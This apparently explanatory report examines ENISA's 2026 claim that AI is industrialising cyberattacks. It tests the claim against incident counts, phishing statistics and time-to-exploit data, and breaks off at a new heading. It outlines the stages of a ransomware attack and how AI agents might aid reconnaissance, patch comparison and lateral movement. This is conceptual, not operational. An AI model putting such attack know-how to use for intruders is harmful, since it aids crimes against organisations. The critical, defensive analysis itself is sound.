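# ENISA's 2026 assessment that AI is industrialising cyberattacks

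## What the EU cybersecurity agency said, and what "industrialising" means

On 10 November 2026, the broadcaster Euronews reported that artificial intelligence (AI) is industrialising cyberattacks and shrinking the time attackers need to exploit software flaws. The article, Jonathan Benton's *AI is industrialising cyberattacks and shrinking the time for exploitation* (2026), credited the finding to "the latest report from ENISA", the European Union Agency for Cybersecurity. A cyberattack is a deliberate attempt to break into, steal from or disable someone else's computer systems. Criminals attack for money, governments mostly for espionage, and hacktivists to advance a political or ideological cause.

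The EU set up ENISA in 2004 and later strengthened it through the Cybersecurity Act. The agency, based in Greece, advises on EU cyber policy, works on security certificates for technology products and helps member states prepare for attacks. It has no police powers. Much of its information about attacks comes from national authorities, companies and public sources.

ENISA publishes two series of assessments. The annual *Threat Landscape* analyses recorded incidents by the victim's sector, the kind of attacker and the method. ENISA (2026) published the current edition, *Threat Landscape 2026*, in September, and it covers incidents from 2025. The *State of Cybersecurity in the Union* comes out every two years and covers both the threats and the member states' readiness for them, with policy recommendations. According to the report's web page, ENISA must write it under Article 18 of NIS2, the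 EU directive that obliges organisations in important sectors to manage cyber risks and report serious incidents. The first edition of the report appeared in December 2024.

Euronews drew on the second edition of the *State of Cybersecurity* report, which ENISA released on the day of the article. According to the summary under the Euronews headline, AI creates opportunities for both better defence and attack, which closely matches what other journalists found in the report that day.

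### ENISA's findings on AI

*AB Siber Güvenlik Ajansı*, an article by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, reports ENISA's view that AI acts as a multiplier, strengthening both attack and defence. ENISA also says that advances in AI models are speeding up both the detection of vulnerabilities and their exploitation. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or equipment that an attacker can use, and an exploit is the code or procedure that does so.

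Anadolu Ajansı's report gives no figure for either statement. The first leaves open whether attackers or defenders gain more. The second could also help either side, since a software maker who finds a flaw early can repair it before anyone attacks. "Shrinking the time for exploitation" is therefore a fair paraphrase of only half of what ENISA wrote.

*European cyber security watchdog* (Kitson, 2026) lists more concrete uses. Criminals use AI to write convincing phishing messages, which trick people into handing over passwords or money or into running malicious software (malware). They also use it to build fraudulent websites and make deepfakes, which are synthetic audio or video that imitates real people. They use automation to find vulnerabilities faster and develop malware. The list doesn't show how often attackers do these things, or whether the attacks work better than older ones.

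When ENISA's executive director, Juhan Lepassaar, presented the report, he said that recent advances in frontier models (the most capable current general-purpose AI models) and a series of attacks on refrigeration systems had exposed gaps in Europe's defences. CERT-SE's *EU varnar för cyberincidenter i kyl- och fryssystem* (2026) dates the attacks from 11 October. In the remarks that Anadolu Ajansı carried, Lepassaar treated the two developments as separate and did not blame the refrigeration attacks on AI.

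In the same report, ENISA names ideology as the leading motive behind incidents and hacktivist groups as the most active attackers. Kitson adds that ideological attacks generally did little damage. ENISA's claim about AI is therefore about a change under way in how people attack, not about why most of the recorded attacks happened.

### Whose word is "industrialising"?

The word "industrialising" does not appear in Anadolu Ajansı's account or in Kitson's, and Euronews did not use it consistently. Its French edition said AI was speeding up attacks. Its German edition first referred to industrialised attacks, then changed its headline to *ENISA-Chef warnt nach Kühlschrank-Hacks* (2026), in which Lepassaar, the head of ENISA, warns that household appliances could be the next target. The other two accounts do not include that warning, which suggests that Euronews had remarks from him beyond the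 report. He may have used the word himself, but without a quotation it is safer to treat it as Euronews' summary.

Four months earlier, ENISA had used a similar phrase about vulnerability discovery rather than cyberattacks. In *ENISA's view on Cybersecurity in the Frontier AI Era*, a July 2026 note for national authorities and policymakers, ENISA (2026) wrote that vulnerability discovery is "becoming increasingly industrialised". The agency meant that finding one more flaw now costs less, and that the number of disclosed flaws is growing faster than many organisations can repair them. It gave the example of an unnamed company that had about 80 entries in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, in the first quarter of 2025. A year later the quarterly figure was close to 500, and with tools based on frontier models the company reached about 500 a day.

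This is a second-hand report of one company's experience finding flaws with its own tools. To carry out an attack, someone must also turn the flaw into a working exploit, find a victim who has not fixed it, get in, and do something profitable or damaging. Finding flaws more easily helps with the first step, but how much it changes the later steps is an empirical question. ENISA also says that the July note focuses on the dangers of frontier models and leaves out their security benefits, so the note is a poor guide to how the two compare.

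### The "substantial" threat level

ENISA rates the overall cyber threat to the EU as "substantial". EconoTimes' *EU Cybersecurity Posture Improves, but Threat Level Remains Substantial* (2026) explains that this means organisations may be targeted directly or breached through recently discovered vulnerabilities. It also means that serious disruption is a realistic possibility for the EU's own institutions and for the "essential and important entities" that NIS2 regulates.

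For a hospital or a port operator, this rating means that managers should plan for a possible attack and know how they would keep working during one. It does not forecast that they will be attacked next year. The definition also singles out recently discovered vulnerabilities, so an organisation's exposure depends partly on how quickly it installs security updates. The rating covers only the threat. A separate index in the same report scores how well prepared the member states are, so ENISA can find that Europe's defences have improved even though the threat level has not changed.

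ENISA gave the same rating in its first edition, which covered July 2023 to June 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ENISA Launches First State of EU Cybersecurity Report*. AI models became far better at finding and exploiting flaws between the two editions, but the rating did not change. Such a broad category can hide a good deal of change, but the rating is not evidence that AI has made Europe's situation worse.

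### An attack, stage by stage

AI could change some parts of an attack a great deal and others hardly at all. For example, a criminal group might want to extort money from a mid-sized manufacturer with ransomware, malware that encrypts a victim's files so the attackers can demand payment for unlocking them.

The group begins by choosing a target. It can scan the internet for machines with known weaknesses, but ordinary software has done this for decades, so AI has little to add. Or it can study a particular company to learn who works in accounts, which suppliers send invoices and how the managing director writes emails. That used to take a person hours, and criminals reserved it for victims who could pay a lot. A language model can do much of this reading in minutes and in any European language. If AI changes target selection, organisations that previously received only crude attacks should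 start to receive carefully tailored ones.

Next the group has to get in. One way is phishing, where fluent, personal messages avoid the clumsy grammar that used to give many frauds away. Another is to exploit a vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers use before a repair exists, while an N-day is already public. N-days stay dangerous because organisations take time to test the repair, or patch, and schedule the update. A skilled person can also often work out what the flaw was by comparing the program before and after the patch. ENISA's July note lists this among the problems that frontier models make more pressing, because a model can speed up the comparison. The agency also quotes CERT-EU, the security team of the EU institutions, which considers the newest models dangerous chiefly because they can combine several small flaws into one working attack. Some attackers instead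 hide malware in an update from a supplier that the victim trusts.

Once inside, the intruders usually control one unimportant computer. They have to move through the network, collecting passwords and permissions, until they reach the systems that matter. Specialists call this lateral movement. It has been hard to automate because every network is different and the intruder must keep deciding what to try next. It is also the kind of work developers build AI agents for. These are models that use tools such as a browser or a command line to carry out many steps on their own. ENISA wrote in July that frontier models can run whole campaigns, from the first survey of a target through lateral movement to the theft of data. The agency cited no case to support this claim, which needs one more than any other claim in the note.

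The attacker then steals data or disrupts systems. Ransomware groups commonly copy a victim's data before they encrypt it, so that they can threaten to publish it. Copying and encrypting were quick long before AI, but finding out which of a million files would hurt the victim most took time, and a language model can help with that. ENISA cites industry research in which the median time from first entry to the removal of data had fallen to 72 minutes. It also cites research by the security company Palo Alto Networks, in which the victim's own logs contained signs of the intrusion in 75% of breaches. The signs were scattered across different tools and nobody acted on them, an old weakness that does more damage when attackers move faster.

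Last, the group has to get paid. Ransomware operators publish samples of stolen data on leak sites to pressure victims, negotiate a price, and then launder the payment so they can spend it without being caught. AI can draft the negotiating messages. It helps much less with laundering, which depends on exchanges, accounts and people willing to take risks. That may limit how much extortion increases as break-ins get easier.

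Many attacks skip most of this. In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, the favourite method of hacktivists, the attacker floods a website with traffic until it stops responding. The attacker doesn't break in or steal anything, so there are few steps for an AI model to improve.

### Cybercrime was an industry already

Long before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, most criminals bought or rented tools and services from one another rather than carrying out all of these stages themselves. Developers wrote ransomware and leased it to partners for a share of the takings. Brokers broke into company networks and sold the access. Others sold phishing kits, which contained fake login pages and software to collect what victims typed into them, or hired out networks of hijacked computers by the hour for DDoS attacks. A buyer needed some money and a rough idea of what to do, but didn't have to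 do the programming.

In the *Threat Landscape*, ENISA describes phishing as a business that increasingly relies on kits and services for hire. It expects crime to remain a leading source of disruption because criminal networks are mature and offer specialised services. The summary also notes that criminals, state-backed groups and disinformation campaigns all continued to work AI into their operations during 2025. But when ENISA explains how attackers reach large numbers of victims, it first discusses shared tools and techniques that scale.

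Much of what "industrialising" suggests, such as division of labour, standard products and customers who need no skill of their own, therefore arrived without AI. This complicates every comparison over time. If phishing doubled between two years, the cause could be better kits, cheaper kits or AI inside the kits, and a count of phishing messages would not show which. AI's own contribution has to be something the rental market could not already supply. It is most likely to be found in work that is hard to sell as a standard product, such as tailoring messages and making decisions inside an unfamiliar network, and in work for which there were never enough specialists, such as finding new vulnerabilities.

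### Four things to measure

Testing the claim requires a definition of industrialisation. The July note mentions four changes that make a workable one: more attacks, faster attacks, a lower cost per attack, and less skill needed from each attacker. One can happen without the others. An espionage service might work faster without attacking more often, and a fraud gang might send ten times as many messages without making them any cleverer.

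| Measure | What would support the claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Counts made the same way each year rise, above all for phishing, fraud and the exploitation of vulnerabilities | Counts stay flat, or DDoS attacks explain the growth |
| Speed | Attackers exploit published flaws sooner, and get from entry to theft sooner, once capable models are available | The acceleration began before models could write exploits and has not steepened since |
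| Cost | Rented tools and stolen access become cheaper, or attackers turn to victims too small to have been worth the trouble | Prices and the mix of victims stay as they were |
| Skill | Untrained people carry out attacks that used to take specialists, and do better in tests than equally untrained people without AI | Only experienced attackers gain much |

Volume may be the most misleading of the four, because the number of recorded incidents also depends on how diligently people report them. Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report serious incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities, according to CERT-SE. In its July note, ENISA expects mandatory reporting and the larger number of regulated organisations to sharply increase the number of reports. European counts for 2026 and 2027 could therefore rise even if attackers' behaviour did not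 change.

Speed is usually measured by the time to exploit, the number of days between the publication of a vulnerability and its first known use in an attack. If the attack came first, as with a zero-day, the number is negative. The average can therefore mislead, because a year in which investigators uncover many zero-days will lower it even if nobody has become quicker at attacking published flaws. In the July note, ENISA says the window has shrunk from years to months and now "potentially" to hours or minutes, and cites industry research that attackers can turn a new flaw into a weapon within 15 minutes of disclosure. That figure describes what the quickest attackers can do, not what most victims face.

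The effect of faster attacks also depends on how quickly defenders patch. In the November report, 45% of surveyed IT service providers took more than three months to patch critical systems (Zorz, 2026, *EU cyber scores look healthy*). An attacker who needed two weeks to write an exploit already had plenty of time against a company like that, and gains little by cutting the two weeks to an hour. Organisations that patch within days have the most to lose from faster exploitation, because their speed has kept them safe so far.

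Attackers' costs are harder to observe, since criminals do not publish accounts. Prices on underground markets are a partial substitute, though sellers may not lower their prices when their costs fall. The choice of victims is probably better evidence. If tailored attacks become cheap, small firms and private individuals become worth attacking, and the average loss per victim could fall while the total rises.

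For skill, the central idea is uplift, which means how much better or faster a person does a task with AI than without it. Beginners have been able to rent attack kits for years, so the relevant comparison for industrialisation is between a beginner with AI and a beginner with a kit. A beginner with a language model will almost certainly outperform a beginner with nothing. ENISA reports in its July note that existing models can come close to the results of frontier models when skilled security experts work with them, which hints that expertise has kept its value. If so, people who already knew how to attack gained first from AI, and everyone else gains only as models come to need less guidance.

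## Incident counts: how much AI shows up in recorded attacks on Europe

If AI has led to more attacks on Europe, the increase should eventually appear in ENISA's yearly *Threat Landscape*. *Europe's technology backbone is becoming a cyber target* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the current edition covers 8,257 incidents recorded in 2025. ENISA sorted them by type, motive and sector, but none of its headline percentages measures the use of AI. The agency discusses AI in the text, relying largely on what other organisations have published, and the best-known AI figure in the series came from a company that sells protection against phishing.

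### How ENISA builds the dataset

ENISA's analysts work mainly from publicly available sources, supplemented by anonymised information from member states and members of the agency's Cyber Partnership Programme. The previous edition, *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025* (Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues, 2025), defines a cyber incident as an event that compromises the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information systems, networks or data. A DDoS attack that takes a ministry's website offline for ten minutes qualifies. Read strictly, the definition excludes a phishing email that the recipient deletes, although the most obvious way AI can help criminals is by helping them send more and better phishing emails.

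Open sources also over-represent attacks that the attackers publicise. Hacktivists often announce their DDoS attacks and ransomware groups often name their victims, so these incidents become public quickly. Spies try to stay hidden, and Boutemeur and colleagues write that cyberespionage campaigns typically become public between six months and more than four years later. The figures for 2025 therefore probably miss much of that year's spying.

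The analysts then clean the data. News reports may say only that an attack hit "private companies" or "Europe", and some victims work in several sectors. To avoid inflating the threat, the analysts choose one sector or enter "unknown". In the 2025 edition, 28.5% of incidents had no specific sector.

ENISA handles uncertainty partly through validated sources, confidence scores and structured analytical techniques intended to remove bias, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *ENISA Cybersecurity Threat Landscape Methodology*, a short EU summary of the method. In the 2025 edition, ENISA marks its own assessments with fixed phrases for probability, such as "highly likely", to separate them from what others reported. It links an attack to a country only when a national authority or a trusted security company has already done so.

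These safeguards mostly concern whether an event happened and who was behind it. An analyst can be certain that a ransomware attack took place without knowing how the criminals wrote the email that got them in. In the 2025 edition, ENISA classed what followed the email as unknown in about 73% of phishing cases. Records that often don't show what happened after the email are unlikely to show what software wrote it.

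### What each percentage measures

The 2026 edition opens with a page of percentages that can't be compared directly because they are calculated from different totals. Hinton (2026) worked through several of them for insurance readers in *ENISA Threat Landscape 2026 Separates Volume From Impact*. The counts below are approximate because ENISA publishes only percentages.

| Figure in the 2026 edition | Share of what | Approximate count |
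|---|---|---|
| DDoS, 51.3% | All 8,257 incidents | 4,240 |
| Unauthorised access, 39.5% | All incidents | 3,260 |
| Ideology-driven, 57.3% | All incidents | 4,730 |
| Financially motivated, 29.3% | All incidents | 2,420 |
| State espionage, 5.9% | All incidents | 490 |
| Phishing, 77.8% | Apparently cases of social engineering | Unknown |
| Exploitation of a vulnerability, 60.4% | Unauthorised access with a known way in | 103 |

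DDoS attacks dominate the dataset but do little harm. Hinton reports that organisations in the most critical sectors described them to ENISA as "noise". Public administration accounts for 31.8% of all incidents, and 81.8% of those were DDoS attacks, so roughly half of all DDoS attacks in the dataset hit government bodies. A busy election season could therefore raise the total considerably even if criminals did nothing new.

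The count also doesn't weight incidents by size. Pogorelec describes a ransomware attack on one IT supplier in Sweden that affected about 200 local and regional authorities. An analyst could record this as one incident, equal to a brief outage on a town's website, or as about 200, one for each victim. Bendiek, Hemmelskamp and Rottinger (2026), in *Cyber Activity Balance 2025*, use a separate collection, the European Repository on Cyber Incidents, and look at the intensity of incidents as well as their volume. Intensity matters for the claim about AI because better tools could make attacks more damaging without making them more numerous.

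ENISA gives the 77.8% figure for phishing in a sentence about social engineering, which means tricking people into doing what an attacker wants, so it most naturally means that phishing made up 77.8% of social engineering cases. It cannot be a share of all incidents, because more than half of those were DDoS attacks, which don't involve phishing. It also doesn't measure how many phishing messages criminals wrote with AI.

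The 60.4% for vulnerabilities needs even more care because ENISA's summary doesn't specify the cases it covers. Hinton found them in a parenthesis on page 11 of the report. The figure applies only to unauthorised-access cases where ENISA could identify how the attacker got in, which were 5.2% of all unauthorised-access cases, or about 170 incidents. 60.4% of those is about 103 incidents, or 1.2% of the dataset.

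Those 170 cases are probably not typical either. As Hinton notes, an exploited vulnerability leaves evidence that an investigator can name, such as a catalogue number, a warning from the manufacturer and a history of patches. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password can be much harder to trace, so the sample probably overstates the role of vulnerabilities. It is also much too small to show whether attackers started exploiting them faster during 2025, which would take separate data on the time to exploit.

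### Why the two editions do not make a trend

The 2025 edition covers 4,875 incidents from July 2024 to June 2025. At first sight, the rise to 8,257 is what industrialisation should produce.

| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition | Apparent change in number |
|---|---|---|---|
| All incidents | 4,875 | 8,257 | up 69% |
| DDoS | 76.7%, about 3,740 | 51.3%, about 4,240 | up 13% |
| Ideology-driven | almost 80%, about 3,900 | 57.3%, about 4,730 | up about 20% |
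| Financially motivated | 13.4%, about 650 | 29.3%, about 2,420 | nearly four times as many |
| State espionage | 7.2%, about 350 | 5.9%, about 490 | up about 40% |

The shares in the table are misleading without the counts. DDoS attacks and espionage both increased in number, but their shares fell because other incidents increased faster. The DDoS share fell from about three quarters of the total to half.

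Financially motivated incidents account for over half of the 3,382 additional entries. AI should also have the most effect on these incidents, through phishing, fraud and extortion. But Hinton notes that ENISA added data breaches and fraud to what it tracks under cybercrime between the two editions. That change would raise the count of financial crime even if criminals were no more active, and the published figures don't separate its effect from any real increase.

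The periods also overlap. ENISA moved to the calendar year, so both editions cover January to June 2025, which is half of the later edition's period, and an attack from those months could appear in both. ENISA discloses both changes and maintains that the wider tracking did not substantially alter the trends and rankings. Hinton accepts this for the rankings but not for the shares, which changed considerably.

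Some categories do not match between editions. The 2025 edition classed 17.8% of incidents as "intrusion" and 0.4% as "unauthorised access", while the 2026 edition uses unauthorised access as the main category for break-ins. A reader who compares only the matching labels will wrongly conclude that unauthorised access increased almost a hundredfold.

The phishing figures in the 2025 and 2026 editions have different bases, so they can't show whether phishing grew or declined. In the 2025 edition, phishing was the way in for about 60% of the cases with an identified entry route. Comparing that with the 77.8% in the 2026 edition would suggest that phishing grew. But in the small group of unauthorised-access cases that ENISA could diagnose for 2026, vulnerabilities and misconfigured or accidentally exposed systems account for 81.1%. If the categories don't overlap, that leaves at most 18.9% for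 phishing, stolen passwords and everything else, which would suggest that phishing fell sharply.

Hamlaoui (2026), in *European Cyber Threat Landscape 2026*, gives 11,079 incidents for ENISA's 2024 edition and attributes the later drop to 4,875 to a change of method. If that is right, the method changed both when ENISA's total more than halved and when it then rose by 69%, so neither change is good evidence of whether AI has made Europe more or less safe.

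### A second count, from the EU's own institutions

CERT-EU keeps separate records, and its *Threat Landscape Report 2025* (2026), published in April, covers a much narrower set of potential victims, namely the EU institutions, which it calls Union entities, and the organisations around them. CERT-EU also uses a different unit, tracking "malicious activities of interest" and the groups behind them, including activity that never led to a successful break-in.

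In 2025, CERT-EU identified at least 174 groups acting against EU institutions or their surroundings, up from 110 in 2024. Espionage and prepositioning, in which intruders secure access for later use, made up 38% of the recorded activity, and cybercrime 30%. In ENISA's data, espionage accounts for 5.9%. Both figures can be right because the two bodies draw on different evidence. EU institutions attract spies because they hold diplomatic and political secrets, and CERT-EU studies suspicious activity directly, so it finds espionage that hasn't yet reached the press. ENISA's open sources contain far more website outages, which reduces espionage's share of the total.

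The increase in groups looks like stronger evidence of rising volume than ENISA's total, but CERT-EU also widened its coverage. CERT-EU says in its highlights that it analysed threats against 90 partner organisations for the first time. It also reports that attackers targeted 198 of the software products the institutions use, 80% more than in 2024. Some of that rise may be real, but a team that watches more organisations should expect to see more groups and more targeted products.

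CERT-EU attributes cybercrime's larger share partly to a real trend and partly to its own expanded monitoring, which used automation and AI. ENISA also used AI "in a limited capacity" to help collect and process the data for its 2026 edition. AI can therefore raise the number of recorded attacks even if no attacker uses it, because it lets analysts read more. Neither organisation has published an estimate of the size of this effect.

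According to the CERT-EU web page for the report, the team responded to only nine significant incidents during the year, and the institutions had critical exposure to only five of the 174 groups. These numbers are so small that a change of one or two from year to year would mean little.

### What ENISA writes about AI

In a section of the 2025 edition headed "Predictable use of AI", Boutemeur and colleagues describe groups linked to China, Iran and North Korea that used Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT mainly as research assistants, to work faster, study targets and avoid detection. Criminals used altered models such as WormGPT and FraudGPT to automate social engineering and develop malicious tools faster. ENISA assessed that, before 2025, attackers had mostly used consumer AI tools to try to improve existing operations rather than gain breakthrough abilities. Purpose-built malicious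 AI systems began to appear early that year, which particularly concerned the agency.

The section also covers attacks that involve AI in other ways. Criminals set up fake websites for popular AI products, such as the video generator Kling AI and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, and used them to spread malware. Others planted malicious code in the models and software packages that AI developers download. Fake AI apps attract victims through a familiar brand name, and the criminals behind them may not have used AI at all. A count of "AI-related incidents" that included these cases would measure AI's popularity as well as its usefulness to attackers.

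ENISA writes that public evidence suggests people misuse AI tools more often than they attack AI systems, but it gives no figures for either. It also gives none for the "continued integration" of AI into attacks that it notes in the 2026 edition. Even a reliable count for influence campaigns would be hard to generalise from, because the 2025 edition's data on them came from the EU's diplomatic service, covered only activity with suspected links to Russia, and carried a warning against drawing conclusions about general trends.

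The press release for the 2026 edition, ENISA's *Exploring the evolution of the cyber threat landscape*, adds that attackers are expected to make more use of emerging AI models. This is a forecast, although it appears among the highlights of a report about 2025. CERT-EU writes that attackers "increasingly turned to" AI, but also gives no figure. These claims may be correct, since analysts who read hundreds of case reports can notice a change well before anyone can measure it. But their impressions don't show what share of attacks involved AI.

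Readers can easily assume that descriptions like these are supported by the numbers beside them. For example, *Cyber resilience before accession* (2026), from the EU Institute for Security Studies, an EU research body, mentions the 4,875 incidents and the "growing use of AI in malicious activities" in the same sentence. A reader could conclude that ENISA had found the growth by counting the incidents.

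Boutemeur and colleagues use "industrialisation" to refer to phishing kits for hire. One such service, Darcula, imitated more than 200 organisations, and its customers targeted people in over a hundred countries. So ENISA applied the word to phishing more than a year before Euronews applied it to AI, and this business model could have grown without language models.

### Where the 80% figure comes from

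According to the 2025 edition's executive summary, AI-supported phishing campaigns "reportedly" made up more than 80% of observed social engineering worldwide by early 2025. Coverage of the report soon highlighted AI phishing. *Reading the ENISA Threat Landscape 2025 report* (Paganini, 2025) listed it in the opening summary between ransomware and state-backed espionage.

Boutemeur and colleagues make a narrower claim in the body of the report, where they write that over 80% of all phishing emails identified between September 2024 and February 2025 reportedly used AI "to some extent". They cite a report on phishing trends by KnowBe4, a company that sells security training and email protection. The figure does not come from ENISA's 4,875 incidents.

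The claim in the body of the report is about emails, but the summary extends it to social engineering in general, which also includes fraudulent phone calls, text messages and fake job offers. Many of these tricks need no AI. For example, both editions mention the spread of ClickFix, in which a fake verification prompt on a website persuades visitors to run harmful commands on their own computers. It works because the prompt looks familiar, so it doesn't depend on well-written text.

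ENISA does not explain how KnowBe4 detected the use of AI in emails. One common approach is to use a classifier, a program that estimates from patterns in a text whether a model wrote it. Classifiers miss some AI-written emails and wrongly flag some human-written ones. If *p* is the true share of AI-written emails, *s* the share of those that the classifier catches and *f* the share of human-written emails that it flags, then it reports *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*) as the share of emails written by AI.

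Suppose a classifier caught every AI-written email but also flagged half of the human-written ones. It would flag 80% of all emails only if 60% were AI-written. If only 20% were AI-written, it would have to flag three quarters of the human-written emails to reach 80%. Classifier errors alone are therefore unlikely to have produced the 80% figure if AI-written emails were rare.

The phrase "to some extent" is a bigger problem because it could cover an email that a model wrote entirely, one that a criminal wrote and a model translated, and one in which AI produced only some of the hidden code. By now, it would also describe many legitimate office emails. In addition, a security company sees the email that reaches its own customers and products, which may not resemble the email that everyone else receives.

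Even if the 80% figure were perfectly accurate, it would be weak evidence of industrialisation. It would show that criminals had adopted a cheap and convenient tool, but not that they sent more phishing emails than they would have without it. To find out whether AI-written messages fool more people, researchers can run phishing trials that compare them directly with messages written by people.

### The faulty references

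ENISA has edited the 2025 edition twice since publication, in December 2025 and January 2026. The log on its last page lists both changes as "References edited", with no reason given.

The likely reason is ENISA's own use of AI, which is embarrassing for a report that warns about AI. heise's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports* says researchers at the Westfälische Hochschule, a German university of applied sciences, tried the links in two ENISA reports and found that many did not work. Citing the magazine *Der Spiegel*, heise says 26 of the 492 footnotes in one of the reports were incorrect, or about 5%.

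Some of these links had probably never worked, although links often break because a website has moved its pages. One supposed Microsoft address contained the name APT29, a common label for a Russian hacking group. Microsoft calls the group Midnight Blizzard, so it would be unlikely to use APT29 in its own address. Language models often produce addresses that look right but don't lead anywhere.

According to heise, the two reports had come out the previous October and November. ENISA's website dates the *Threat Landscape 2025* to 1 October 2025 and a report on threats to public administration to 6 November. These dates and the log entries make it very likely that the *Threat Landscape* was one of the two reports, but the 26 wrong footnotes could be in either.

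ENISA admitted "deficiencies" and took responsibility for them. It blamed human error and said it had allowed AI to make "minor editorial revisions". According to osna.fm's *EU Cybersecurity Agency's AI Tools Introduce Errors into Reports*, the agency also insisted that the core content remained valid. Christian Dietrich, one of the researchers, replied that a public authority tasked with issuing reliable and traceable reports had failed to do so.

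ENISA's defence is reasonable for the incident counts, because a broken footnote link doesn't change the dataset. The defence is weaker for the discussion of AI, which relies on citations rather than counts. That section is less than two pages long and has 34 footnotes, many of them to security companies' blogs and reports. If readers can't follow the links, they have little other evidence for its claims.

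The corrections did not fix the 80% figure. In the January 2026 version, the footnote gives the address of KnowBe4's report, but the executive summary still extends the claim to social engineering worldwide. In the 2026 edition, ENISA added a disclaimer saying that experts had reviewed everything AI produced during data collection and processing, and that the report contained no AI-generated content.

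### Why attacks rarely leave traces of AI

Outsiders detected the use of AI in the footnotes because the errors were easy to check, and the agency then confirmed it. Someone investigating a cyberattack usually has neither easily checked errors nor such confirmation.

A victim's records show logins, commands, files and network connections. A command looks the same whether a person typed it, copied it from a manual or had a model generate it. An intruder who works faster than a human can may be using an AI agent, but ordinary scripts have worked that fast for decades. Fluent phishing emails can come from a language model, a translation program, a rented kit or a criminal who writes well. Malware sometimes contains the tidy explanatory comments that models often add, but its author can delete them, and programmers often copy code from one another.

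AI companies have better evidence, because they can see what their customers ask for. ENISA used publications by Google and OpenAI to describe how state-linked groups used Gemini and ChatGPT. But each company sees only its own service, and a request for help with a suspicious script doesn't show whether anyone later used the script, or against whom. Attackers can also run models on their own machines. In its 2025 edition, ENISA said the appearance of Xanthorox AI, supposedly a purpose-built malicious system, likely meant that groups were moving to customised tools on local servers to avoid detection. The best evidence therefore comes from a few cases that companies and investigators have documented in detail.

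Most entries in an incident dataset do not establish whether the attacker used AI. An entry that does not mention AI does not show that the attacker worked without it. Analysts also cannot assume that a well-written email or a fast intrusion must have involved AI, because their counts would then reflect their own expectations.

The total number of incidents can't show whether AI is causing more attacks either, because even several hundred extra incidents would barely change it. Suppose AI caused 400 of the roughly 2,420 financially motivated incidents in the 2026 edition. That would be a serious amount of additional crime, but it would raise the overall total by only about 5%. ENISA's total rose by 69% between two editions that used different methods, so a 5% effect would be too small to detect within that increase.

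The existing data also stop at the end of 2025, more than six months before ENISA published its July note on frontier models, so they cannot show what attackers have done with models released in 2026. The edition covering 2026 could offer the first fair comparison, if ENISA keeps the calendar year and the wider categories. The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty will complicate the comparison from September 2026. Comparing January to August 2025 with the same months of 2026 would largely avoid that problem, but ENISA would have to publish its counts by month.

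## Vulnerability data: how fast published flaws are exploited

Incident records rarely show whether an attacker used AI, but vulnerability records include dates. Most known flaws have an entry in the CVE list, software makers date their patches, and security companies log the first attacks they see. Researchers can measure the time between these events, so the second half of the Euronews headline, about the shrinking time for exploitation, is easier to test than the first. The best-known average has fallen a long way, but most of the fall came before AI models were much use for writing exploits, and part of it comes from how the average is calculated.

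### The dates in a vulnerability's life

An honest researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the software maker in private and keeps it secret while the maker writes a patch, an arrangement called an embargo. The maker then releases the patch, and the flaw appears in the CVE list, often on the same day. From then on, attackers can use the description and the patch to write an exploit for computers that still run the old version. If an attacker does so, a security company may notice days or months later. Each organisation that uses the software installs the patch on its own schedule.

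The time to exploit is the date of the first known attack minus a starting date, but researchers use different starting dates. Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, counts from the release of the patch, according to *The find-fix asymmetry* (2026), an online essay about patching speeds. The security company VulnCheck counts from the flaw's publication in the CVE list. In *State of Exploitation 2026*, Garrity (2026) treats that date as a rough substitute for the day defenders learn of the flaw.

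The result is negative if the attack came before the starting date. The data omit attacks that nobody noticed, so the first attack may have come earlier than any of these figures show.

The measured time to exploit can depend a good deal on the starting date. In October 2026, two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, leaked before the patch was ready. Ezra and Zhang (2026), in *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck*, an article for the investment firm a16z, write that attempts to exploit them reached Amazon's decoy servers 12 hours before the patch and four days before disclosure. The time to exploit is therefore −0.5 days counted from the patch and −4 days counted from disclosure.

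### Mandiant's falling average

Mandiant has the longest series. Its *M-Trends 2026* (2026) gives the first value and the last two, and *The find-fix asymmetry* gives the ones in between.

| Period | Average days from patch to first known attack |
|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 |
| 2020 | 44 |
| 2021–22 | 32 |
| 2023 | 5 |
| 2024 | −1 |
| 2025 | −7 (estimate) |

Mandiant's average covers both zero-days and N-days, and only the zero-days can make it negative. The average is (1 − *z*)*n* − *zw*, where *z* is the share of zero-days, *w* is the average number of days between a zero-day's first exploitation and its patch, and *n* is the average number of days between an N-day's patch and its first exploitation.

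Suppose attackers exploit N-days 20 days after the patch and zero-days 20 days before it. If half the flaws are zero-days, the average is 0 days. If the share of zero-days rises to 60%, the average falls to −4, even though attackers exploit each kind of flaw no faster than before. Slower defence can also lower the average, because *w* grows when attackers use a zero-day for longer before anyone notices it or when the maker takes longer to repair it.

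Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* (2024) attributes the largest drop, from 32 days to 5, partly to zero-days considerably outpacing N-days in 2023. Mandiant's sample for that year had 138 exploited flaws, 97 of them zero-days and 41 N-days, according to matthewnichols (2024) in *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends*, a post on Google's security forum. For the N-days, CPO Magazine reports a median of 15 days from disclosure to exploitation. An organisation that patched within two weeks was therefore ahead of attackers on roughly half of the N-days, which the five-day average does not show.

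A rising share of zero-days explains the later drop less well. In its review of zero-days, Google counted 90 among the flaws disclosed in 2025, within the range of 60 to 100 a year that it has seen for five years. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation* (Greig, 2026) gives Google's total for exploited flaws in 2025 as 127. If both counts cover the same kinds of flaws, zero-days made up about 71% in 2025, against 70% in Mandiant's 2023 sample. The fall from 5 to −7 days would then have to come from faster attacks on N-days or from zero-days that stayed in use for longer, which Mandiant's average doesn't separate.

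The average also counts only the first attack on each flaw. At least four groups probably exploited a flaw in SAP NetWeaver, a platform for business software, before SAP released a patch in April 2025, and Google's analysts tracked six more groups that exploited it afterwards. Because the first attack came before the patch, the flaw adds one negative number to the average however fast those six groups moved, even though they are the attackers a company can avoid by patching promptly.

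### Lists of exploited vulnerabilities

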